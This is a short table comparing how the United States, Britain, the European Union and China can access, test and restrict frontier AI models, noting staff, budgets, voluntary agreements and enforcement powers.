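| United States | Moderate: five developers have testing agreements, and export licenses identify chip buyers, but developers can decline to share unreleased models | Strong in hacking, through the NSA; thinner elsewhere, with CAISI on about $10 million a year | Strong over exports, as the Fable order showed; no license requirement for domestic releases |
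| Britain | Moderate: early access to models and some companies' internal monitors, all voluntary and briefly restricted at Washington's request | Strong: more than 100 technical staff and the Zero Energy tests | Weak: no power to demand, delay or withdraw a model |
| European Union | Potentially strong: notice of large training runs and binding requests for documents; the research exemption may limit both | Limited: 36 people in the evaluation unit, plus outside experts | Strong on paper: market restrictions and fines of up to 3% of revenue, not yet used against a frontier developer |
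| China | Strong on public services, through registration; unclear on internal models | Strong on content; unproven on hacking, weapons and loss of control | Strong: the regulator can keep a service from the public, but it has aimed its tests at speech |
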